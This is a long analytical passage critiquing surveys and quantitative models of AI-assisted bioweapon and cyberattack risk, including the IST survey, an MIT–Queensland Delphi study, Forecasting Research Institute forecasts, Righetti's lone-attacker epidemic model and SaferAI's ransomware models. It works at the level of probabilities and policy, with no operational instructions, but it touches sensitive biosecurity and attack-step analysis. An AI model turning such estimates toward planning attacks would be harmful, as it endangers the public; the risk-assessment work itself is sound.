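Here *p* is the share in the sample (0.52), *n* is the number of people (25), and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. The result is roughly 33% to 70%, so the share of the whole profession who think AI favours attack could be anywhere from a third to more than two thirds, given the same 13 answers. To narrow the range to about five percentage points either side, IST would have needed about 385 randomly chosen specialists, and it may be hard to find that many who know both biological weapons and AI.

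Chance affects results from the full sample less. Of the 111 people surveyed, 72% were concerned about adversarial misuse, and the same formula gives a range of 63% to 80%. If the sample were random, most people in the wider population would very probably share that concern.

#### Who replied

But IST recruited participants through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others, so this was a convenience sample rather than a random one. People tend to recommend colleagues who share their interests, and those who think AI matters are more likely to spend 50 minutes answering questions about it.

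A modest difference in willingness to reply can distort the result a good deal. Suppose that half of the 350 people invited were worried about some danger. If 40% of the worried people replied and 24% of the others did, IST would have received 70 worried answers and 42 unworried ones. It would have reported that 62.5% of practitioners were worried, when the true figure was 50%. Doubling the number of invitations would not change the reported figure if the response rates stayed the same.

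In the foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, describe the sample size as "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction". But a larger sample reduces only the effect of chance, not the bias from who replies. The discussion of limitations is more careful and says the survey probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue. IST could have learned more about the bias by putting two or three short questions to some of the 239 people who did not take part.

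In the foreword, Shanahan and Reiner write that most respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. This is true of 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both relevant questions, but those 34 people are only 31% of the full sample. Many of the others also gave an opinion, which was that they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level.

#### Who paid, and how the options appeared

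The Future of Life Institute published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Alarming survey results would help its cause. IST says its authors alone are responsible for the analysis, and there is no sign that anyone changed an answer. A funder can still influence a survey through the choice of topics, or because people who dislike the funder's aims decline to take part.

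Some of the results would not help a campaign for a ban, which makes deliberate steering of the survey less likely. Only 12% of respondents wanted to prioritise safety strongly over speed, while 38% preferred a balance, and most put the chance of a catastrophe with 10 million deaths below 10%. However, these results do not show who declined to answer. Repeating the survey with a different sponsor would be a better test.

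Every respondent also saw the answer options in the same order. People who are tired or in a hurry may favour options near the top of a list, and these small preferences don't cancel out when everyone sees the same list. The effect is most likely in questions that ask for a top three, such as the one that produced the 72%. It probably did not put adversarial misuse first, since that option led the next by 21 percentage points. Closer rankings, such as the 70% and 68% among the cybersecurity challenges, deserve more caution.

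### The MIT and Queensland Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, asked for probabilities, whereas the IST survey asked most of its questions about weapons in words such as "critical" and "concerned". The study's 272 participants came from 37 countries and considered 24 risks, from discrimination to loss of control. They answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November, and 214 completed all three rounds. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the analysis.

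The participants were specialists in AI risk. To qualify, they needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They did not need any knowledge of weapons. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own summary, mentions participants including risk managers from banks and other large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, university researchers and government policymakers.

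Participants estimated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 experts in the study's title, at most 84 rated "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", because only 84 people claimed expertise in it. The category was also so broad that a specialist in malicious software could reasonably claim to know it, and would then be rating biological weapons as well.

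#### A hundred points over five levels

Each expert had 100 points to divide among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was by late 2030. The study described the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
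| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

An expert might put 5 points on negligible harm, 10 on minor, 30 on substantial, 40 on severe and 15 on catastrophic. This is more informative than choosing one level, because two experts who both think severe harm is most likely may disagree about catastrophic harm, with one giving it 2 points and the other 30.

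For weapons and cyberattacks, the experts' mean estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 21.0%, with a 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. This assumed "business as usual", in which companies and governments keep their current practices and add no new measures against AI risks. The mean fell to 12% under "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The interval shows how much the mean might change with a different set of similar experts, not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth. The mean could also come from a divided panel. If 70 of the 84 experts had said 9% and the other 14 had said 81%, it would still be 21%. That split is hypothetical, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts differed sharply over how much probability to give to catastrophes. The team has published its data, so others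 can examine the spread.

Both figures are conditional forecasts, and the conditions were vague. The researchers kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short because they feared that more detail would push experts towards particular numbers. One expert may therefore have imagined better company testing and another a licensing law. The drop from 21% to 12% shows that the experts think sensible measures would help a great deal, but governments cannot use it to decide which measures to choose. The experts also did not say how likely each scenario was, so there is no overall forecast for 2030.

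#### A catastrophe can be financial

An outcome counted as catastrophic, the highest level, if it killed more than a million people, cost $100 billion, or caused comparable harm to democracy, privacy or human rights. The weapons item was also broad, covering malicious software, autonomous weapons, powerful conventional explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A wave of cyberattacks could therefore count as catastrophic because of financial losses alone.

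Some experts thought cyberattacks had already reached the catastrophic level. One put that level at $20 billion a year, apparently by dividing $100 billion by the five years of the forecast, and wrote that cyberattacks cause more economic damage than that each year. Another expert could read the $100 billion as the cost of a single disaster, which is much harder to reach. Two experts who expect the same attacks could therefore rate a catastrophe as almost certain or very unlikely, depending on which reading they use.

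The researchers had run into a version of this problem before the study began. They first set the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion, but test participants pointed out that this was too low, and estimates of current damage from some risks were already higher. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion, which left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion does not fit any level.

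Peter Slattery, one of the study's main researchers, also talked mostly about computers when he explained why the item ranked so high. He told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that AI is especially good at coding and that most modern infrastructure depends on software that attackers can search for flaws. His explanation suggests that cyberattacks account for much of the 21%, but the study has no separate figures to confirm this. An expert who gave 19% to enormous cyber losses and 2% to a deadly epidemic would have entered the same number as one who reversed those figures. The 21% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that someone will use AI to kill a million people.

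#### The overlap with "dangerous capabilities"

Another item, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", had the highest probability of catastrophe, at 21.5%, which also fell to 12% with mitigations. It covers systems with abilities that could cause mass harm, such as developing weapons and attacking computer networks.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* places a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could come about through misuse, through an AI system that pursues the wrong goals or by accident. According to the study, the two categories overlap, and an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

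Many experts may therefore have counted the same imagined attack twice, so the two results should not be added together. Taken at face value, the averages imply that the chance of at least one of these catastrophes is between 21.5%, if every weapons catastrophe also counts as a dangerous-capabilities one, and 42.5%, if the two never coincide. The study did not collect a combined estimate. A high score on one item also does not confirm the other, since both may measure the same worry.

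#### What further rounds can correct

Seeing other participants' answers and reasons between rounds can help people correct errors. Someone who has misunderstood a definition may notice that everyone else read it differently, and someone who has overlooked an argument can take it into account. Anonymity also helps, because a junior researcher can disagree with a famous professor without either knowing who the other is.

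A Delphi panel can only share knowledge that at least one member has. If no member has tried to grow a pathogen, more rounds will not reveal how often such attempts fail. The rounds also cannot change who joined. Of the 826 people known to have been invited directly or through other participants' suggestions, 163 took part. Most of the other participants came through targeted outreach or a public self-nomination form. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and may worry most about the risks they specialise in. It adds that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, a pattern that a later section examines.

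Agreement after several rounds is also ambiguous, because experts may move towards the middle when the arguments persuade them or just because they can see where the middle is. The questionnaire also filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, so keeping an old estimate took no effort. The panel did not converge much on catastrophic harm anyway. The researchers set no test of consensus for severity, and they say the method "exposes rather than resolves" the remaining disagreements.

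For weapons, a better design would have split the item into cyberattacks, biological weapons and the rest, and used separate scales for deaths and financial losses. The researchers considered dividing the risks more finely but decided that this would overburden participants, who already had to rate various groups' vulnerability to each risk and responsibility for it. A study of weapons alone could include the finer categories without overburdening participants.

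### Comparing the surveys

The two groups appear to disagree about how important weapons are. In the IST survey, 72% of respondents put adversarial misuse among their top three threats. In the Delphi study, only 26.8% of the 272 experts put weapons and cyberattacks among the three risks that concerned them most.

Most of the difference could come from the lists of risks that respondents chose from. The Delphi study listed 24, so an item would receive 12.5% if people chose at random, and the highest score was 26.8%. It also split misuse into several items, so votes for weapons, disinformation, fraud and dangerous capabilities counted separately. IST's respondents could express most of the same worries with one option, adversarial misuse. The experts in both studies ranked deliberate misuse first, but the percentages are weak evidence of which group is more worried.

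These sources agree, but they are not completely independent. Tkeshelashvili was the lead author on the IST report and one of the experts who co-wrote the Delphi study, though one person cannot have changed the results much.

AI Impacts' earlier and much larger survey also asked people outside the weapons field about AI's dangers, in this case 2,778 published AI researchers. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points for a result near 50%. Even a question put to only 5% of the respondents would have about 139 answers and a margin of about eight points. But a precise measure of AI researchers' beliefs can still be a poor guide to weapons risks, because these researchers are well placed to judge how soon models will master a skill but have no special knowledge of whether someone with that skill could produce a pathogen or avoid the police.

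AI Impacts assigned most of its questions at random, while IST let respondents choose the parts that matched their expertise. IST's respondents therefore knew more about the subject, but only 25 of them answered questions about biological and chemical weapons. Survey organisers could get answers that are both expert and representative by first listing the specialists in a field, then inviting a random selection of them and reporting how many declined.

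## Conditional forecasts of human-caused epidemics

The Delphi panel's 21% figure covered many kinds of weapon and loss. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists, biosecurity specialists and superforecasters about a much narrower risk, a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They estimated how likely it was and how that probability would change if AI models reached particular levels of skill. Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, then used some of their answers in a model that estimates a similar risk step by step.

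### The forecasters and the question

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of biological engineers, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, about eleven in biosecurity alone and about eight in laboratory biology alone. Most had a doctorate, and the group had much more relevant expertise than the Delphi panel. However, it was a convenience sample, and the workshops probably attract biologists who are more worried than most.

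The 22 superforecasters had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, but no tournament can score anyone on many events as rare as this one.

"Human-caused" is a broader term than "deliberate". Taken literally, it includes laboratory accidents, so a forecaster who worries about leaks could give a higher baseline than one who considers only attacks, even if they agree about the risk of terrorism.

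### From 0.3% to 1.5%

The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. At that rate such an epidemic would happen about once in 330 years, and the chance of at least one in a decade would be 3%.

The Forecasting Research Institute then described thirteen possible AI capabilities and asked the experts for a new forecast assuming each one. In the best-known scenario, a model matches the top team out of five on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to work out what went wrong in virology experiments. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% a year, or 14% over a decade. It rose by about as much for some of the other capabilities.

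The superforecasters gave similar answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. They also thought that AI could raise the risk several times over, even though they have no professional stake in biosecurity and often differ with experts about extreme outcomes.

The experts also gave a median forecast of 1.25% for a world in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. This is slightly lower than their forecast for a world in which a model does well on a test of troubleshooting questions. The gap is small and may be chance, since only 46 people answered. But one would expect the practical skill to be far more alarming than the test result, so some experts may have treated the test result as a sign of something larger.

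### What a conditional forecast compares

To give a conditional forecast, a forecaster sets aside every future in which the stated event does not happen, and asks how often the epidemic occurs in the futures that remain. For an epidemic *E* and a test result *T*,

P(*E* given *T*) = P(*E* and *T*) ÷ P(*T*).

The formula does not require *T* to cause *E*. Rain is more likely when a barometer falls, but the falling barometer does not cause the rain. Similarly, a model that matched top virologists by early 2026 would be evidence that AI was advancing faster than expected. By 2028 there might then be better models of every kind, more automated laboratories and cheaper copies of today's best systems. All of these could raise the risk of an epidemic, so forecasters have to include them to answer correctly.

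Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of fast AI progress, in which case a model passes the test and the epidemic risk is 1.5%. Otherwise no model passes and the risk is about 0.17%. The overall forecast is

0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% ≈ 0.3%.

This forecaster gives the same two figures as the experts, 0.3% without the condition and 1.5% with it, even though the skill that the test measures has no effect on the risk in this example. If a company trained its model to fail the test, the risk in the fast world would still be 1.5%. Another forecaster might think that help with virology was the whole danger and that removing it would bring the risk back down. The survey's two medians fit either belief, so they cannot show how much risk a company would avoid by removing one skill from its models.

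By the same arithmetic, a forecaster who gives both the 0.3% and the 1.5% cannot consistently put the chance of a model passing above one in five. The 0.3% is an overall forecast, so it already includes the futures in which a model passes. At any higher chance, those futures alone would contribute more than 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%. The median participant expected a pass only after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

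Models passed the test within months of the survey, as a later section describes, but 1.5% is not necessarily the experts' current forecast. They gave that figure for a result in the first quarter of 2026. An expert surprised by an earlier pass might conclude that AI is moving even faster than the scenario assumed, or that the test was easier than it looked and is weaker evidence of danger. Learning the experts' current forecast would require asking them again.

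### What safeguards might achieve

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how much two protections would lower the risk once AI had enabled many non-experts to make influenza virus. Under the first, developers of the most advanced models would keep the weights private and defend against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. Under the second, major economies would require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check both customers and orders. With both in place, the median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the increase over the baseline. The experts also expected the risk to fall close to the baseline in a milder scenario, in which AI had enabled 10% of non-experts to make the virus.

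This is the most useful result for governments, because it suggests that the experts saw the danger as manageable even if models became very capable. Mandatory screening would also obstruct attackers who do not use AI, so the risk with screening and no AI progress would presumably be below 0.3%. With safeguards in place, AI's contribution is the difference between that unknown figure and 0.4%, which is presumably more than 0.1 percentage points.

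These forecasts are conditional as well. Governments of major economies that have agreed on mandatory screening probably also take biosecurity seriously in other ways, such as watching for outbreaks. Some of the fall to 0.4% may reflect those other efforts. If so, a government that passed the screening law and did nothing else would get less protection than the figures suggest.

### How widely the answers varied

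Righetti, who worked with the institute on some of the survey's detailed questions, shows that participants disagreed widely about how often people with different training could make a virus in a laboratory. Their estimates spanned several orders of magnitude, even with the most extreme ones excluded.

The experts' reasons partly explain their disagreement. Those who expected failure told Righetti that even supervised students need months to carry out such procedures, and that getting a method from one laboratory to work in another takes much trial and error. Others replied that much of the evidence on tacit knowledge dates from the 1980s and 1990s, and that procedures have since become simpler and instruction easier to find. They also pointed out that an attacker could learn faster than a typical novice, who may need years.

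Persistence matters as much as talent. The median participant thought that about 35% of would-be attackers who put in a month's work would still be trying after three months, and about 5% after a year. For a science graduate, the estimated chance of success rose from 0.8% after three months' work to 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Righetti combined the two sets of answers and calculated that about 85% of successes would come from people who worked for six months or more. An AI model would therefore have to speed novices up a lot in the first few months, before most of them gave up, to change the number of successes much.

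Many participants gave a very low probability that anyone already knows of a virus design that could cause an epidemic, and many gave a very high one. Both experts and superforecasters were split this way, partly because of the question's wording. Some of those who answered above 95% cited viruses that had caused past pandemics, although people may now be immune to them. Others were unsure whether to account for quarantines and other public health measures.

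Forecasters' estimates of epidemic risk moved notably closer together when Parry and colleagues later showed them the results of a laboratory trial and one another's forecasts. Some of the original disagreement was probably about facts that a trial can establish.

### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

A survey participant can reach 0.3% by any route, or by none. Righetti wanted readers to see each step, so he broke the risk into parts and gave a number for each:

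expected deaths a year = people able to make and release a virus × share who try each year × chance that the virus causes an epidemic × deaths if it does.

He calculated the number of capable people by multiplying a group's size by its chance of success in a laboratory and its chance of overcoming practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police.

Unlike the survey's question, his covered only deliberate attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people, leaving out accidents, states and larger organisations. But it included smaller epidemics, counting any with more than 10,000 deaths, a tenth of the survey's threshold.

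His AI scenario had two conditions. In a controlled trial, AI would have to raise by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work within three months. AI would also have to help graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rated "satisfactory", or 7 out of 9. In a 2023 RAND exercise, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

The table shows Righetti's main inputs for three groups of people, with his figures for today before the arrow and those for the AI scenario after it. The figures in the rows for able people and attacks are products of his rounded inputs, so they differ slightly from the results of his simulations.

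| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Success in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Success with practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Able people | 19,500 → 39,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 26,000 → 520,000 |
| Share who try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
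| Chance of an attack each year | 0.59% → 1.17% | 0.16% → 3.43% | 0.03% → 1.04% |

The bottom row adds up to about 0.77% a year today. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, so the annual risk is 0.2 × 0.77%, or about 0.15%. In the AI scenario the row adds up to 5.6%, which gives an annual risk of about 1.1%. His simulations, which draw each input at random from a range of plausible values, produce 1.05%.

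The AI scenario changes both the size of the risk of an attack and its source. PhD biologists account for about three quarters of the risk today but only about a fifth in that scenario, where most of it comes from science graduates. A policy of monitoring a small number of specialists would make sense today but would miss most of the risk in the AI scenario.

Righetti estimates 2,000 deaths a year today and 14,000 with AI, a difference of 12,000. He values the additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. These figures are medians from his simulations. Multiplying his annual risks by his figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives averages of about 3,800 deaths a year today and 26,000 with AI. The averages are higher because a few simulated pandemics are enormous.

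In a more extreme scenario, AI or other tools would also help someone find a new virus as dangerous as the one that caused COVID-19. The annual risk would rise slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths would reach about 52,000 a year, mainly because each epidemic would kill more people.

### Which inputs come from records

The estimate of the number of people has the strongest evidence. Righetti scaled up US statistics on degrees and household wealth to the whole world. He had to judge how many older graduates still have relevant skills and how much money an attacker would need, but his range for each group spans only about a factor of ten or less.

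Records also helped in estimating deaths per epidemic, since historians have data on natural epidemics going back to 1600. Most of those epidemics were fairly small, and a few were vast. Applying the data to an attack takes judgement, because an attacker would choose a virus deliberately but might have to settle for one that is easy to make.

Righetti compared several kinds of plots to account for practical obstacles. A database of attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to obtain CBRN weapons lists 48 cases of individuals seeking biological agents, of whom ten succeeded. Another study covered 23 sophisticated robberies, of which five failed. Two of the 32 plots to kill a US president since the Second World War injured their target. None of these is a close match, and Righetti used them mainly to rule out very high and very low figures. He then raised the estimate for novices, because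 anyone who had managed the laboratory work would probably be unusually capable.

Righetti's estimates of the chance of laboratory success rest mostly on judgement. An earlier study by twelve experts put that chance at 55–75% for highly skilled people and 0–5% for novices. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied about 11% for PhD biologists and 1% for science graduates. Righetti chose 20% and 1%. His estimate of the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic is even harder for readers to check, because he drew heavily on private conversations and withheld details that might help an attacker.

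The weakest input is the share of people who would try. Righetti found about two cases in thirty years of science graduates who might have pursued an epidemic virus if they had been able to. Most terrorists want publicity for a cause rather than as many deaths as possible, and an infection could reach their own supporters. But a few ideologies favour indiscriminate killing, and a person acting alone may have no supporters to protect. Public records may also miss many attempts. They show about one US incident involving the poison ricin every three years, while some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people with such intentions was above ten a year.

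Righetti summarises the survey's answers for PhD biologists as 1 to 100 attempts per million people a year, and considers some of them unreasonably high. A simple calculation supports him, since a rate of 100 per million among 19,500 able biologists would mean about two capable attackers every year, which the world would probably have noticed. His own estimate of 0.3 per million implies one about every 170 years.

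The historical record allows only a rough test of the model. If the chance of an attack were 0.77% a year, the probability of thirty years without one would be 79%. If the chance were 3% a year, that probability would still be 40%.

### Changing one input

Suppose that AI improves only the science graduates' success in the laboratory, and everything else in the table stays as it is today. If *L* is their success rate in per cent, the annual risk of an epidemic is roughly

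0.12% + 0.031% × *L*.

At today's 1% this gives a risk of 0.15%, which rises to 0.28% at 5% and 0.43% at 10%. A tenfold improvement in graduates' skill slightly less than triples the risk, because PhD biologists already account for most of today's risk and few graduates want to attack anyone.

The share of people who try has a stronger effect, because each group's risk is multiplied by it. If Righetti's figures for this share were ten times too high in all three groups, the risk would be 0.015% today and about 0.11% with AI. His range for PhD biologists runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of 100, so an error of that size is within what he considers plausible.

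He also assumed that twice as many able graduates and other non-specialists would try if AI made success more likely. This is a reasonable guess, since people seldom spend months on something they expect to fail at. But without it, the AI scenario gives about 0.7% a year instead of 1.1%, so nearly half of the increase depends on a change in people's intentions that laboratory trials don't measure.

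Righetti may also overstate the effect outside the trial, because he adds the trial's ten percentage points directly to the success rate of graduates everywhere. The trial lasts three months, and he estimates that only about a third of would-be attackers who put in a month would continue for that long. The others would stop before they got the trial's full benefit.

His ranges reflect most of these doubts. He gives a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4% for today's annual risk and 0.15% to 13% for the AI scenario. Today's risk could therefore be higher than his central estimate for the AI scenario. He can still be fairly confident that AI would raise the risk, because most of the uncertain inputs are the same in both scenarios. For example, if the share who try is lower than he thinks, both figures fall.

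### What eleven reviewers estimated

Righetti paid six experts and five superforecasters to check his work in March and April 2025. He chose experts with differing published views, including Rocco Casagrande, who had tested Anthropic's early models, and Kathleen Vogel, a scholar who has questioned whether the threat is a "phantom menace". Each reviewer read a draft, spent about five hours on the estimates and could override the model's result with a final judgement. The reviewers then saw a summary of one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own.

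| | Righetti | All eleven reviewers | The six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual risk today | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Annual risk with AI | 1.05% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths a year today | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected deaths a year with AI | 14,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Difference in deaths | 12,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |

Righetti says the reviewers' estimates mostly matched his, which is fair given how wide everyone's ranges are. But the estimates match poorly on the difference AI makes, which is what a company or government needs to know. The reviewers' medians imply half as many extra deaths as his, and the experts' medians imply a sixth as many. The experts' figures also fit together badly, since their estimate of the risk triples while their estimate of expected deaths rises by only 40%. This can happen when a different person supplies the median for each question, and with six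 people, one changed answer can move a median a long way.

Much of the gap comes from the estimated number of capable people, which rises from 89,000 to 981,000 in Righetti's simulations but from 75,000 to 350,000 in the median expert estimate. One reviewer did not see AI "solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor". Another thought the cost of equipment and materials would limit the increase no matter how good the advice became. Three declined to raise the share who try, and one of them called any such change too speculative. One reviewer, however, expected attempts to become more common in every group, with the largest increase among science graduates.

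The reviewers read Righetti's reasoning before giving their own numbers, so some of the agreement may be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has just seen. The survey's participants had not seen his estimates, so their answers are a better check in that respect. The two exercises are still not independent. Righetti used the survey to set several of his inputs, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the five superforecasters because they had given high-quality answers in it.

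The resemblance between the survey's rise from 0.3% to 1.5% and Righetti's from 0.15% to 1.0% is therefore weaker support than it looks. The figures also describe different things. Survey respondents estimated the risk in a world where a model had passed a test, including anything else that might be different in that world. Righetti changed only the inputs he thought AI would affect and held the rest fixed. His estimate is closer to what a company needs when deciding whether to add a safeguard, but it leaves out any effect of AI that he did not build into his model, including faster vaccines and better detection of outbreaks.

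## Expert estimates inside models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Righetti divided the risk of an engineered epidemic into parts and chose most of the numbers himself. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, divides cyberattacks in a similar way but asks panels of specialists for many of the numbers. Its models measure harm in US dollars.

### Turning one question into many

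*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how to answer a broad question, such as how much AI will add to the yearly cost of cybercrime, by combining answers to many narrow ones. Few people could answer the broad question directly, but someone who has spent years defending company networks may have a good idea of how often an intruder gets from one computer to the next.

The researchers start by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations, so they keep only those that are plausible, common in past records and likely to change with AI. For example, they exclude scenarios in which amateurs attack well-guarded defence sites.

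They then divide the attack into steps, using a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK that sorts attackers' activities into 14 broad aims, such as getting into a network or removing data from it. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test of AI, but a list of them may omit a route into the network that a specialist judging the attack as a whole would have considered.

The researchers next set a baseline, the expected loss if AI gave attackers no useful help. They draw it from incident reports, government figures and security companies' data, and a specialist reviews the result. In one check, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that he read them carefully, but not that the other nine were right.

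To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers pick a benchmark for each part of the model and describe one of its tasks to the experts. They ask how likely the attacker would be to complete the step with help from an AI model that solves this task more than nine times out of ten but usually can't solve harder ones. Repeating the question with harder tasks gives an estimate for each level of AI ability, including levels no model has reached yet.

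Finally, a computer combines the answers in repeated simulations, much as in Righetti's model. Each simulation draws all its values from one expert's ranges, and the simulations together show a spread of possible losses.

#### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI collects the estimates with a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the evidence alone and gives four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. For example, an expert might guess that a step succeeds 30% of the time and be 80% confident that the true rate is between 20% and 50%.

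The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. They do not have to agree. Afterwards, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers combine these second estimates mathematically. IDEA differs from the Delphi study of 24 AI risks mainly in that participants talk to each other directly.

#### A worked example

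SaferAI's models use this formula:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × loss per success.

This formula resembles that of Anterola and colleagues, but counts attackers and their attempts separately, because AI could both attract new criminals and let existing ones work faster. The probability of success is again the product of the probabilities of the steps. The numbers below are invented.

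| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 250 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then locking the data | 40% | 50% |
| Loss per successful attack | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $40 million | $148.5 million |

Without AI, 2,000 attempts with a 4% chance of success lead to 80 successful attacks. With AI, 3,000 attempts with a 9% chance lead to 270. The expected loss nearly quadruples, although no input rises by more than half.

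An attacker can complete some steps in more than one way. For example, an attacker might be able to try both a stolen password, with a 20% chance of working, and a software flaw, with a 10% chance. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%.

### A pilot on malicious software

Before building full models, SaferAI tried the method on a single step. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, described a criminal group that uses targeted emails to get into a large US company and steal from it. They asked experts how likely the group was to succeed in developing and deploying its malicious software. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated this probability at 25% without AI. The experts were told to assume the group had full access to the AI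 model, so their estimates don't account for any protection from safeguards.

The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking contests. The time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle is a rough measure of its difficulty. Murray and colleagues chose five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours.

The researchers invited twenty experts from government, universities, think tanks and research laboratories. Eleven accepted, and nine took part in the two-hour online workshop. Two left after the first hour, and the researchers later excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. That left answers from seven people for the two easiest puzzles and from five for the rest.

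The experts worked in two separate groups. The table gives the means of their final estimates, calculated from the individual answers that Murray and colleagues published.

| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
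| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time, which reliably solved puzzles that take up to about half an hour, raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. They put the chance at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

For the hardest puzzle, the two groups gave very different estimates. The three people in Group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in Group B both answered 38%, so the overall mean of 58% isn't close to anyone's answer. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so an AI that solves such hard problems would help them greatly. Group B replied that contest puzzles are neat and isolated, while real malicious software has to work in a messy environment. They also thought few criminals know how to use AI models efficiently.

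The split appeared early. The experts had discussed only the first puzzle when they gave their initial answers on the second, yet everyone in Group A said 35% or more and everyone in Group B said 30% or less. That first discussion may have influenced each group's later answers, or people with similar views may have landed in the same group by chance. There were too few experts to tell which.

#### The researchers' own doubts

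Participants asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had and how well they could use AI. Some experts seem to have assumed different answers to these questions. It was also unclear whether the AI could solve a puzzle every time or only once. A few puzzles may have taken people a long time because they were tedious, in which case the time taken is weak evidence of an AI's skill.

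The experts saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some felt pressure to raise their estimate each time. They had only fifteen minutes per puzzle, including discussion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call the study a pilot. They suggest that Group B's answers could serve as a cautious lower bound, but agreement among two or three people cannot establish one.

Both groups had the same benchmark results, but they disagreed because they interpreted success at contest puzzles differently when judging what it means for real crime. Murray and colleagues therefore think more puzzles of this kind would not help. Trials comparing people working with and without AI would give more direct evidence.

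### Nine attack scenarios

SaferAI and its partners then built nine full models of cyberattacks, ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by leading states. They asked 43 experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. These nine worked on one scenario, in which criminals attack small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Each expert had to give about 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. This process takes weeks or months, so the researchers used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. The simulated experts were five versions of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, each instructed to answer as a different kind of security specialist.

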